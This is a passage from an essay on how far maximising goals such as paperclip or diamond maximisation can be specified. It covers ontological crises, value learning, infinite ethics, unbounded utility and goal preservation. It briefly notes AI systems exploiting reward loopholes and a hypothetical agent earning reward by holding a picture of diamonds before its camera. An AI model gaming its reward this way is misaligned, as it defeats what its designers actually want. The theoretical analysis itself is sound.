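To find φ, de Blanc uses a second translation in the opposite direction. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold when it starts from the old model, and both models should predict similar observations. A program searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

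He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The program matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle places. The last column below applies the same translation to a second goal, in which each step to the right adds 1 to the agent's utility.

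| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

These are sensible answers, but de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would need far too much computing for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible movements stay the same. Even for the corridor, the search got stuck on several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten attempts.

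A more basic difficulty is that the old goal may not determine what the new one should be. In a corridor with four places, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same place, but in a corridor with five they are not. The program chooses the right end because the agent can see it. If the programmer cared about the distance from the left, perhaps because a heater stood there, the agent would stand in the wrong place.

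The method also finds the closest match even when nothing matches well. For an AI whose goal is to save souls, it would assign the value of a soul to whatever in the new model behaved most like one. That might be a pattern of brain activity or a habit of going to church, and the AI's designers might not want it to maximise either.

### A goal as simple as making diamonds

De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a problem that separates this difficulty from the complexity of human values. The problem is to write a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible if run on an unrealistically powerful computer (Yudkowsky, 2015, *Diamond maximizer*).

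The definition on Arbital, the website that hosted the problem, is about as exact as a definition of a material can be. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. It counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The value of a whole history of the universe is

U = the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four others

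with each atom's time measured by a clock that travels with it. If 10^22 atoms stay in a diamond for ten years, they add 10^23 atom-years. On a probe moving at 80 per cent of light speed, they would add only 6 × 10^22 in ten years of Earth time, because their clock would run slower. Atoms on the surface of a diamond have fewer than four carbon neighbours, so the machine would prefer large diamonds to small ones.

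Even with this definition, a programmer has to connect "carbon atom" to something in the machine's model of the world. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* explains why this is hard, using AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. These explanations can be any programs that correctly predict its observations, and there is no general way to look inside an arbitrary program and count the diamonds. A programmer could reward AIXI for seeing diamonds through its camera, but AIXI could then earn the reward by holding a picture of diamonds in front of the lens.

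De Blanc rejects goals defined by observations for a similar reason. Designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes computing utility from the model the agent builds from its observations. The agent then has a reason to keep its camera clear, because a good view of the world helps it pursue its goal. But the designer still has to connect the words in the goal to parts of a model that the agent hasn't built yet.

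LessWrong then describes a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, as a designer unaware of nuclear physics might have built it. Counting diamonds is easy in such a universe. But when the agent runs in the real one, it finds evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. The simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what it sees. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and nobody knows what that would lead it to do in ours.

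This weakens Tegmark's claim that goals expressed purely in physical quantities are the only programmable goals guaranteed to remain well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. The guarantee holds only if the physics used to state them is final, and he accepts that physics is unfinished.

New physics can also reveal borderline cases. An agent that discovered neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, was really carbon. Arbital's definition settles this, but nobody could have written that part before neutrons were discovered. According to LessWrong, the problem will probably arise long before a machine discovers any new physics. A machine might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and a rule written for the old representation would stop working.

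### Concepts that survive a change of theory

Some more recent work gives reason to think that many goals would survive. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a concept is certain to have a counterpart in someone else's model. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables, quantities that they infer and don't observe directly. Both explanations account for everything that connects the two parts. Alice can be sure that her variable is computable from Bob's, whatever his are, if and only if hers meets two conditions:

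- Once she knows its value, neither part tells her anything more about the other.
- She can work out its value from either part alone.

The proof assumes that Alice can work out her variable from either part alone, which means the two parts share that information. Bob's variables account for everything the parts share, so they must contain it. The second condition is needed because Bob might use one of the parts as his explanation, and Alice's variable would then have to be computable from that part.

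Temperature roughly meets both conditions in a container of gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large region gives the same temperature reading, and once Alice knows it, she can learn almost nothing about one region from the detailed motion of the molecules in a distant one. This largely answers de Blanc's worry about the agent that controls temperature. If the agent's quantum model predicts the gas equally well and accounts for what the regions have in common, the agent can work out the temperature from that model, even if the model doesn't represent atoms.

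The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

But the theorem doesn't give an agent a way to find the counterpart in its new model, and many concepts don't meet the conditions. An agent can also change the world so that a concept stops meeting them. For example, if it heats one end of the container and cools the other, the gas no longer has a single temperature.

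*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls this second problem model splintering. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and then restart or replace it. A police AI using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for causing deaths. The paper argues that every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of features like this, and that the features can stop occurring together.

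They want AI systems to extend a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, and they consider continual retraining essential. Retraining could help on Earth, where people would notice the arrests and complain. It would help much less with a probe in another galaxy, which might find or create conditions that nobody at home had imagined, and any correction would take millions of years to reach it.

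### What the paperclip goal leaves open

The paperclip example usually passes over all this. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls the goal of maximising paperclips "radically underspecified". He asks whether staples and C-clamps count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is too flimsy to use. Giving the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that wouldn't settle the matter, because the machine would need to know which similarities were relevant. A full statement of the goal would have to answer at least these questions:

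| Question | Possible answers | Effect on the machine's plans |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a paperclip? | Anything of the right shape, or only something that could hold paper | The first answer favours tiny clips, while the second requires paper |
| When should the machine count them? | On a certain date, or throughout history | It affects how long the machine spends building factories first |
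| Do copies and simulations count? | Only physical clips, or simulated ones too | The machine mines metal or builds computers |
| Which region counts? | Earth, or everywhere within reach | It affects where the finished clips have to be |

The size of the paperclips alone can affect their number more than expansion does. Petersen mentions paperclips 20 nanometres long. An ordinary one is about 33 millimetres long, so its steel would make about 4 × 10^18 of the tiny ones. If the tiny ones counted, a machine that used one galaxy would make roughly 200 million times as many paperclips as one that made ordinary paperclips from all 20 billion galaxies within reach.

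Petersen suggests that the machine would be much less threatening if a paperclip had to have a real chance of being useful, because the machine would then need to leave some paper and people to clip it. That might keep humanity alive, but it isn't much of a safeguard, because the machine could fill planets with people who did nothing but clip paper.

If simulated paperclips counted, the machine would try to get as much computing as possible from its energy, so it might have reason to wait until the universe was colder. It would also have to decide whether running the same simulation a million times counted as making a million times as many paperclips.

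Paperclips outside the reachable universe add the same number to the total under every option, so counting them doesn't change which option is best unless the total is infinite.

### Whether a goal needs so much detail

A designer who doesn't care about the answers could settle all these questions arbitrarily. The resulting goal would be peculiar, but it would be definite as long as the machine could connect it to its model of the world. The goal also wouldn't have to specify an arrangement of particles. For example, the goal of having more paperclips ranks arrangements by how many paperclips they contain and treats those with the same number as equally good.

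Nor does a goal need an end of time. The diamond goal gives a value to a whole history, and so do the utility functions in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015). Someone still has to choose how to value a history. Suppose a machine has three plans for the next century:

| Plan | Clips ever made | Clip-years | Clips on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 1,000 clips a year, each of which lasts one year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
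| Make 5,000 clips at the start, all of which last the century | 5,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Build factories for 99 years, then make 50,000 clips that last | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Each plan is the best by one measure. Tegmark's third step therefore shows that a goal needs a rule about time, and several workable rules exist. His stronger point is about which rule is desirable. Few people care whether a paperclip machine counts clips or clip-years, but choosing arbitrarily between many short lives and a few long ones could be a terrible mistake.

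People also manage with goals much vaguer than these. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the precise goal of keeping an office within 2°C of 20°C with the loosely defined goals that a research department can set and still reliably achieve. Petersen draws on specificationism, the view in ethics that people often reason about what to do by filling in the details of an abstract aim. Someone who wants to be happy, for example, may spend years working out what that involves. An AI could treat its goal the same way, adjusting its beliefs and its more specific aims until they fit together.

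People rarely have to rebuild their values when physics changes. *Ontological crisis in humans*, an essay by Wei Dai, attributes this to people keeping their old picture of the world and consulting the new physics only when they need it. The essay adds that nobody knows how to translate human values fully into physical terms. One reader replied that learning apples are made of atoms hadn't made them harder to eat.

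A vague goal works well when the options are familiar and someone can object to a bad result, so that reply is convincing for apples. But a maximiser searches for the options that score highest, and those are often the ones that qualify only under the loosest reading of a vague word. An office supplies company doesn't have to decide whether a 20-nanometre paperclip counts, but for a machine planning how to use a galaxy, that decision matters more than almost any other.

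Another objection is that an intelligent machine would understand what its designers meant. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reports the view, held by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and others, that a machine would hardly be intelligent if it reduced happiness to the number of smiley faces. But it accepts that poorly specified goals are a real problem, since AI systems already exploit loopholes in the rewards people give them. A machine could understand that its designers meant happiness, but this would change its behaviour only if its goal depended on what they meant.

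### Pointing to what people want

Designers could tell the machine to find out what people want and do that. They wouldn't have to define happiness or anticipate every discovery in physics. A popular approach is to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, gives the example of a machine that watches a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby. She may have run in to save the baby, or because she was cold. If both explanations make her action equally likely, it gives the machine no evidence about which is right.

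Suppose a machine initially assigns equal probability to a woman being a rescuer and to her seeking warmth, and then detects her staying outside an empty warehouse that is on fire. If she would do this 95 per cent of the time as a rescuer and 10 per cent of the time as someone seeking warmth, the probability that she is a rescuer rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 per cent. With enough observations of enough people, a machine might build an accurate picture of what they want.

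*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* applies the same reasoning to any structure in a physical model, such as a brain:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

Here u is a possible utility function, and P(structure | u) is the chance that someone who wanted to maximise u would have chosen that structure. This defines "wanting" without relying on words like "person". But someone has to choose P(u), the probability of each utility function before any evidence, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same brain.

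The machine must also act while it is still unsure which utility function is right. Petersen describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which it averages over the possible functions, weighting each by its probability. This can go wrong if the functions use different scales. Suppose a machine is 90 per cent sure that people want ordinary paperclips and 10 per cent sure that they want as many as possible of any size. Using the steel in one ordinary clip to make 4 × 10^18 tiny ones has an expected value of 4 × 10^17, and leaving the clip alone has an expected value of 1. The machine would make tiny paperclips even though it thought that people probably didn't want them. If the designer rescaled both functions to run from 0 to 1, it would make ordinary ones. But the choice of scale is another decision about values, and watching people may not settle it.

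An indirect goal can also suffer an ontological crisis. LessWrong points out that a machine told to ask its programmers might define programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and then find that the world contains only quantum fields. Wentworth and Lorell's result gives some hope, since people are among the most noticeable regularities in a machine's surroundings. Borderline cases are harder, because the machine would have to decide whether the wishes of chimpanzees or simulated people count, and the answer could affect what it did with whole galaxies.

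Even perfect knowledge of what people want now might not be enough to define the goal, because nobody has settled preferences about most of the futures that a machine could create in another galaxy. The goal could instead be defined as what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think, but they might still disagree with each other, or reach different conclusions depending on what they considered first. Defining the goal by people's wishes makes it easier to state but doesn't guarantee that it has a single answer.

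Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined Tegmark's argument as a challenge to the usual predictions about what AI systems would do. He concluded that this and three other objections were far from conclusive but gave good reasons for caution. For expansion into space, an unclear goal may matter less than Tegmark's argument suggests. A machine that didn't yet know what people wanted could still expect matter and energy to be useful for most of the things they might want, so it would have a reason to collect them while it found out.

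It would also have plenty of time, since by Ord's figures even a million-year delay would put few galaxies out of reach. If no rival were likely to reach the galaxies first, a machine that cared about doing what people wanted could spend that time asking them before it launched anything.

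## Whether an unlimited goal can rank the options

Even if a designer has settled what counts as a paperclip, and the machine can count paperclips correctly in any future it considers, an instruction to make as many as possible may not determine which of two plans is better. This can happen if the universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, if the machine's plans would go on producing them forever, or if a gamble offers prizes with no upper limit.

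### Infinitely many paperclips

According to *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023), inflation, an influential but disputed theory of the early universe, implies that the universe contains infinitely many near-perfect copies of anything that happens here. If these copies exist, there are already infinitely many paperclips. A machine would leave the total unchanged whether it filled the Milky Way with more paperclips or melted down every one on Earth. "Infinite Ethics" (Bostrom, 2011) discusses the ethical version of this problem, in which saving a life adds nothing to the total if the universe already contains an infinite amount of good.

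The usual reply is to compare plans place by place and add up the differences:

Σ (value under plan A − value under plan B)

where the sum is over all places. In this example both plans lead to infinitely many paperclips:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Every other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1, so plan A is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that almost every proposal for comparing infinite worlds agrees with this rule, provided that the differences add up to the same sum in any order.

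They extend the rule to uncertain plans by comparing the chance of each result at each place. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a distant region fills with paperclips. Under plan A it fills on heads, and under plan B it fills on tails. The choice of plan could change what happens at infinitely many places, but each place has the same chance of a paperclip either way, so the machine can ignore the region. For the same reason, it can ignore random fluctuations that might produce objects long after the last stars have died. Its actions might alter those fluctuations, but it cannot predict how.

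This would settle the matter for a machine that was certain its predictable influence was finite. The speed of light and the eventual death of the stars are good reasons to think it is finite, but they don't justify certainty. Tarsney and Wilkinson list some speculative exceptions, such as a future civilisation creating new universes or performing infinitely many computations in a finite time. They don't regard any of these as established physics, but they don't assign them zero probability.

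A tiny chance of an infinite payoff could determine the machine's plans. Suppose it estimates that it has one chance in 10^30 of creating a universe with infinitely many paperclips, and that some research would double that chance. The expected gain from the research is infinite, so it would take priority over filling every reachable galaxy with paperclips. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this kind of priority as a consequence of the theories they are trying to extend.

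In other cases the rule gives no answer. Suppose the machine can put a paperclip in every odd-numbered place in the new universe or in every even-numbered one. The differences between the two options, place by place, are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Adding them in pairs gives zero, but adding two odd places for every even one makes the total grow without limit.

These options both have infinitely many places with a paperclip and infinitely many without, but that is not enough to show they are equal. Suppose the machine starts with paperclips in the odd places and adds one to every second even place. It has added infinitely many paperclips and removed none, yet there are still infinitely many places of each kind, so comparing those totals would show no improvement. Tarsney and Wilkinson report the stronger result that treating worlds as equal whenever they have the same number of places at each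 level of value can conflict even with the principle that a world is better if every place in it is better.

The answer can also depend on whether the machine adds up value by paperclip or by date. In one infinite warehouse, every paperclip starts shiny and one rusts permanently each day. In another, every paperclip starts rusty and the machine permanently polishes one each day. On any day, the first has only finitely many rusty paperclips and the second only finitely many shiny ones, so the first looks better. But each paperclip in the first is shiny for a limited time and then rusty for ever, while each one in the second is rusty for a limited time and then shiny for ever, so the second is better when judged by paperclip.

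### Payoffs that go on for ever

A machine with a fixed number of places to fill would face similar problems if it could keep collecting payoffs for ever. Three common rules for comparing endless streams of payoffs are:

- Discounting multiplies each year's payoff by a factor that shrinks with time, then adds up the results.
- Average reward compares the average payoff per year over longer and longer periods.
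- Overtaking favours a stream if, from some date on, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, gives formal definitions of the last two. Stream x is better than stream y on average if

lim inf (1/n) × Σ (x_t − y_t) > 0

and it overtakes y if

lim inf Σ (x_t − y_t) > 0

Both sums run from year 1 to year n. The limit inferior, or lim inf, is the lowest level that a sequence keeps returning to or approaching as n grows.

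The three rules can disagree even about two streams that differ in only two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Every later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stream B | 0 | 6 | 1 |

At a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, the first two years of A are worth 5 and those of B are worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so A is better. Under the overtaking criterion, B is better because its running total stays one ahead of A's from year 2 onwards. The average payoff approaches 1 in both, so the average-reward criterion ranks them equally.

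Discounting can give every stream of payoffs a finite value, as long as the payoffs don't grow too fast. But it favours earlier payoffs, which weakens an agent's reason to expand into space. The economist Frank Ramsey objected in 1928 that preferring earlier enjoyments came only from "the weakness of the imagination".

Overtaking doesn't favour early dates in this way, but it leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose stream C yields 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while stream D yields 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. C's total is one ahead after every odd year and one behind after every even year, so neither stream overtakes the other.

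Averages can also fail to converge. Suppose C and D take turns yielding 1 a year while the other yields 0. C goes first, for one year, and each later turn is twice as long as the one before. C's average lead over D then keeps swinging between about a third and minus a third.

### Treating every date equally

Economists studying whether a better rule could avoid these faults usually begin with two requirements. Under equal treatment, swapping the payoffs of two dates makes a stream neither better nor worse. Under the Pareto principle, raising the payoff at some dates without lowering it at any other makes a stream better.

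Zame describes a result that Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra published in 2003. No function W that gives every infinite stream a real number can meet both requirements, namely that W(x) = W(y) whenever y is x with two dates exchanged, and that W(x) > W(y) whenever x has at least as high a value as y at every date and a higher value at some date.

The proof works even if every payoff is 0 or 1. It labels each date with a fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction once. For any real number r between 0 and 1, x(r) is the stream that pays 1 at every date whose label is below r, and y(r) is the same stream with one extra 1. Since y(r) is better, its score is higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores.

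For any larger number s, infinitely many dates have labels between r and s, so the extra 1 in y(r) can move to one of them without changing the stream's score. The resulting stream is worse than x(s), which has a 1 at all the same dates and at infinitely many others. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. There would have to be a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1, which is impossible because each gap contains a different fraction and there are fewer fractions than real numbers.

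A machine might still rank streams without giving them scores. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some rankings compare every pair and meet both requirements. But his proof doesn't provide such a ranking. It uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking.

Zame proved that nobody can fully repair this. He considered streams in which each payoff can be any number from 0 to 1, and rankings with these properties:

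- They compare every pair of streams, and do so consistently: if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Exchanging the payoffs of finitely many dates makes no difference.
- A stream that pays more than another at every date is better.

He showed that no such ranking is measurable, which means that the set of pairs in which the first stream is at least as good as the second has no consistent size. If a much weaker axiom replaces the axiom of choice, the usual axioms of set theory aren't enough to prove that such a ranking exists. Even with the axiom of choice, nobody can write a formula for a ranking and prove that it has all three properties.

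Lauwers (2009) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*. He considered rankings of infinite streams of 0s and 1s in which one stream is better than another if its value is at least as high at every date and higher at infinitely many of them. Any such ranking that also treats dates equally must either leave some pairs unranked or have no explicit description.

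Zame also claimed that almost all pairs of streams would be tied under any such ranking. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to Zame's paper of the same title, gives a counterexample in which almost no pairs are tied. His other results still hold. So a suitable ranking could order almost all pairs without ties, but nobody could write it down.

A computer program is an explicit description, so these results limit what a designer can ask for. A designer could favour some dates, as discounting does, leave some pairs of options unranked, as overtaking does, or ignore some improvements, as average reward does. For example, making a billion extra paperclips in year 1 doesn't change the long-run average.

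Completing the overtaking rule would require a way to rank streams such as C and D. Lauwers describes a method that uses an ultrafilter, which consistently decides, for every set of dates, whether that set or the rest of the dates counts as large. C is better if the odd years count as large, and D is better if the even years do. Nothing about paperclips favours odd years over even ones. Tarsney and Wilkinson similarly doubt that anything could make one ultrafilter the right one for ethics.

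Much of the later work therefore accepts rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) includes overtaking among these rankings, and Pivato and Fleurbaey survey many others in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024). Overtaking suits payoffs over time because dates have a natural order. Places in an infinite universe have no such order, and counting them in a different order can change the result.

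### The machine that always waits

A complete ranking doesn't guarantee a best plan. Suppose a machine starts with one factory. Each year it can either double its factories or stop building and switch permanently to paperclips. Each factory makes a million paperclips before wearing out.

| When it starts making paperclips | Factories | Total paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 1 million |
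| After 10 years | 1,024 | about 1 billion |
| After 100 years | 1.27 × 10^30 | 1.27 × 10^36 |
| Never | No limit | 0 |

All these plans can be ranked by how many paperclips they produce, but for every starting date, starting a year later produces more. If the machine decides each year by comparing an immediate start with waiting for one more doubling, it will always wait and never make a paperclip, which is the worst result in the table.

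With a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, the machine would still keep waiting. Each year of waiting doubles the number of paperclips and multiplies the value of each by 0.8, so the total value rises by 60 per cent. If the rate were above 50 per cent, the machine would start making paperclips immediately. No constant rate gives it a reason to build for exactly ten years and then start.

The machine could avoid the worst result by choosing any date and committing to it, or by accepting the first plan that makes enough paperclips. But someone would have to choose the date or decide how many paperclips were enough, and the instruction to make as many as possible doesn't specify either.

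A finite reachable universe solves the problem. Suppose the matter within reach is enough for 10^50 paperclips, ignoring the material in the factories. After 146 years of doubling, the factories could make about 8.9 × 10^49 paperclips, and after 147 years they could use all the matter. By Ord's estimate, each further year of waiting would put about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of range, a loss of roughly 2 × 10^40 paperclips, so the best time to start making paperclips is after 147 years. The speed of light would prevent a real machine from doubling its factories across galaxies so quickly. Its best date would be much later, but waiting would still eventually stop being worthwhile.

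If each plan's outcome were certain, the limit on matter would ensure a best plan, because the number of paperclips is a whole number that can't exceed 10^50, so it can't keep rising forever. But a probability can keep rising forever without reaching 1. Suppose a machine has an even chance of success if it launches its probes after one year, and each extra year of testing halves the chance of failure. Its chance of success rises to 3/4 after two years, then 7/8 after three, and so on. If it lost nothing by waiting, it would never launch. If each year of delay also put one part in 5 billion of the available matter out of reach, it would launch after 32 years, when the loss from another year would exceed the gain from more testing.

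### Gambles with no upper limit

Uncertainty can make a plan's expected value infinite even when every possible result is finite. In the St Petersburg game, which dates from the eighteenth century, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n paperclips. The expected number is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. A machine that values each paperclip equally would therefore give up any fixed number of paperclips to play once, although half of all games pay only two and only one in 512 pays more than a thousand.

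The machine would also give up paperclips to avoid information. Suppose it has a sealed ticket showing its winnings from a game that someone has already played. It can exchange the ticket and ten paperclips for a fresh game. While the ticket is sealed, this is a bad trade, because the fresh game offers the same chances and the machine loses ten paperclips. But if the machine opens the ticket, it will see a finite number. A fresh game will be worth more than that number plus ten, so the machine will make the exchange whatever the ticket shows. It can predict this, so it would give up five paperclips to keep the ticket sealed.

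In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) show that preferences like these violate what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, if an agent would prefer one option no matter which of a possibly infinite list of possibilities it learned was true, it should prefer that option already. They find that agents who violate the principle can also choose strategies that are certain to do worse than an alternative, and can reject expert advice.

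Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, thinks that unbounded utility probably leads to giving up probability itself as a way of representing uncertainty. The St Petersburg game, which pays 2^n paperclips with probability 1/2^n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, shows how a contradiction can arise. A prize of 2^n paperclips is slightly worse than an even chance of 2 or 2^(n+1), which is worth 2^n + 1 on average. If that gamble replaces every prize, the new game should be better than the old one, because every result of the coin tosses now leads to something better. But the new game offers the same prizes with the same probabilities as the old one.

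But the chances of each prize haven't changed. The new game pays 2 with probability

½ × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = ½

It still pays 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on, so the game would have to be better than itself. To avoid this contradiction, a machine with unbounded utility could deny that improving every one of a gamble's infinitely many outcomes improves the gamble, but that principle is hard to give up.

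A reader's reply to *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* is correct that unbounded utility causes no trouble if very large prizes are unlikely enough. The St Petersburg game, for example, would have an expected value of only 3 if its prize were 1.5^n instead of 2^n. But the machine would have to believe that very large prizes are unlikely enough in every situation. If it assigned a probability of even 1 in 10^100 to being offered a real St Petersburg game, its expected number of paperclips would be infinite. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of reaching the game would then have the same infinite expected value as a plan with a 99 per cent chance.

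Large finite promises cause a related problem called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks the machine for 1,000 paperclips and promises to return tomorrow with 10^40, using powers unknown to science. If the machine gives this promise a one in 10^30 chance of being true, the offer is worth 10^10 paperclips on average, so the machine hands over the 1,000. If it is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. The machine can refuse every such offer only if the probability it assigns to a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Larger promises require more extraordinary powers, which might justify this, but the probability would have to fall this fast for every source of enormous prizes, including new physics.

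### The price of a bounded goal

A utility function with a maximum value avoids infinite expectations and satisfies the Countable Sure Thing Principle. This is a strong argument for giving a machine one. Suppose its utility is

U = x / (x + 1,000,000)

where x is the number of paperclips it makes. Utility rises quickly at first and never reaches 1, so no promise can be worth more than 1 multiplied by the chance that the promise is true.

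Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up something certain, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory allows an agent to refuse an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis illustrates timidity with the everyday example of staying at home and running out of toilet paper to avoid the risk of a fatal accident on the way to the shops.

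A series of trades shows why it is hard to escape all three. Suppose the machine is certain to get a million paperclips. Someone offers to multiply the prize by ten in return for reducing its chance of winning by a hundredth of its current value, and keeps repeating the offer. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that each trade looks like an improvement, but after enough of them the machine has only a tiny chance of an enormous reward. After 1,000 trades, its chance of winning is about 1 in 23,000. To avoid this result, it must refuse some trade, or accept every trade and still regard the last prospect as worse than the first.

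The bounded machine refuses quite early:

| Trades accepted | Chance of winning | Paperclips if it wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 million | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 million | 0.9000 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 million | 0.9704 |
| 3 | 97.03% | 1 billion | 0.9693 |

The machine stops after two trades. It would refuse a third at those odds, however large the prize, because even an unlimited number of paperclips would give it an expected utility of at most 0.9703. Someone who wanted paperclips for their own sake might find this absurd. If a designer made the utility function rise more slowly, the machine would accept more trades, but it would still refuse eventually.

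A bounded function can also make the machine's choices depend on things it can't affect, such as the number of paperclips in distant galaxies. If x includes every paperclip in the universe and there are infinitely many, the machine is already at its maximum and has no reason to do anything. If there are 10^30 elsewhere, a few billion more barely change the slope of the curve, so the machine values each one almost equally and accepts the third trade. Counting only the paperclips that the machine makes would avoid this problem.

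Another proposal is to ignore any probability below some threshold. This would protect the machine from muggers and from speculation about new universes, but Tarsney and Wilkinson think the rule is hard to formulate well. Suppose the machine ignores any risk below one in a trillion. It could then ignore ten trillion independent risks of one in two trillion each, although at least one would almost certainly cause damage.

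### How much a finite region solves

If a machine is certain that it can affect only a finite region for a finite time, several of these problems disappear. It can compare any two plans by the difference they make there, without having to compare endless streams. It will eventually run short of matter, so it will stop building factories and start making paperclips. A St Petersburg game with a maximum prize of 10^50 paperclips is worth only about 167, so the machine would never give up paperclips to keep a ticket sealed. Opening the ticket could only help, because the machine would then exchange it if it was worth less than about 157 paperclips and keep it otherwise.

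Tiny probabilities of large gains remain a problem even when the gains are finite. If 10^50 paperclips are possible, one chance in 10^30 of making them all has an expected value of 10^20 paperclips, so a machine that values each paperclip equally would give up 10^19 guaranteed paperclips for that chance. The conflict between recklessness and timidity therefore affects any agent whose possible gains are large enough. The designer also still has to decide how much gains at different dates should count.

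The other problems arise from infinite possibilities, and a machine can face them even in a finite universe. If its goal counts paperclips without limit and it gives any nonzero probability to making infinitely many, that possibility can dominate its plans. To rule this out, the machine would have to be certain that its influence is finite, and no observation could justify complete certainty about that.

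A designer could prevent this by putting limits in the goal itself. The machine could count only the paperclips it makes in a particular region before a particular date, up to a maximum number. It could then rank its options even if its physics turned out to be wrong. It would also miss any real opportunity beyond those limits. Few people would mind that for paperclips, but someone who wanted the machine to create good lives might. Despite the difficulties, Tarsney and Wilkinson find it more plausible to add up value without such limits than to adopt the alternatives they consider.

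## Whether one goal can survive copying, distance and time

An agent that has spread over many stars has to pursue its goal through copies that can't quickly consult each other. A signal from Earth to the nearest star and back takes about eight and a half years. A signal across the Milky Way takes about 100,000 years one way, and a copy in Andromeda, the next large galaxy, would wait about five million years for a reply from home.

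At these distances an agent can't make decisions as one mind, but its parts can still share a goal in a weaker sense, by ranking possible futures in the same order. They would then have no reason to fight, though they could still get in each other's way. Two probes looking for an unclaimed star might choose the same one, especially if they reason identically. They could prevent this without any messages by agreeing on a rule before departure, such as that the probe with the lower serial number takes the star nearer the centre of the galaxy. But such rules work only if each part can rely on the others to keep the goal they left with.

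### Storing a goal for a billion years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would make it possible to perfectly preserve a detailed statement of almost any values. Institutions run by such AI could then pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions change partly because their members die, forget and change their minds. A digital mind could store its goal as data, keep many copies, and check each working copy against the original.

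A simple vote shows how well copying works. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping in any century. The machine keeps three copies and, at the end of each century, resets them all to the majority value. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flipped:

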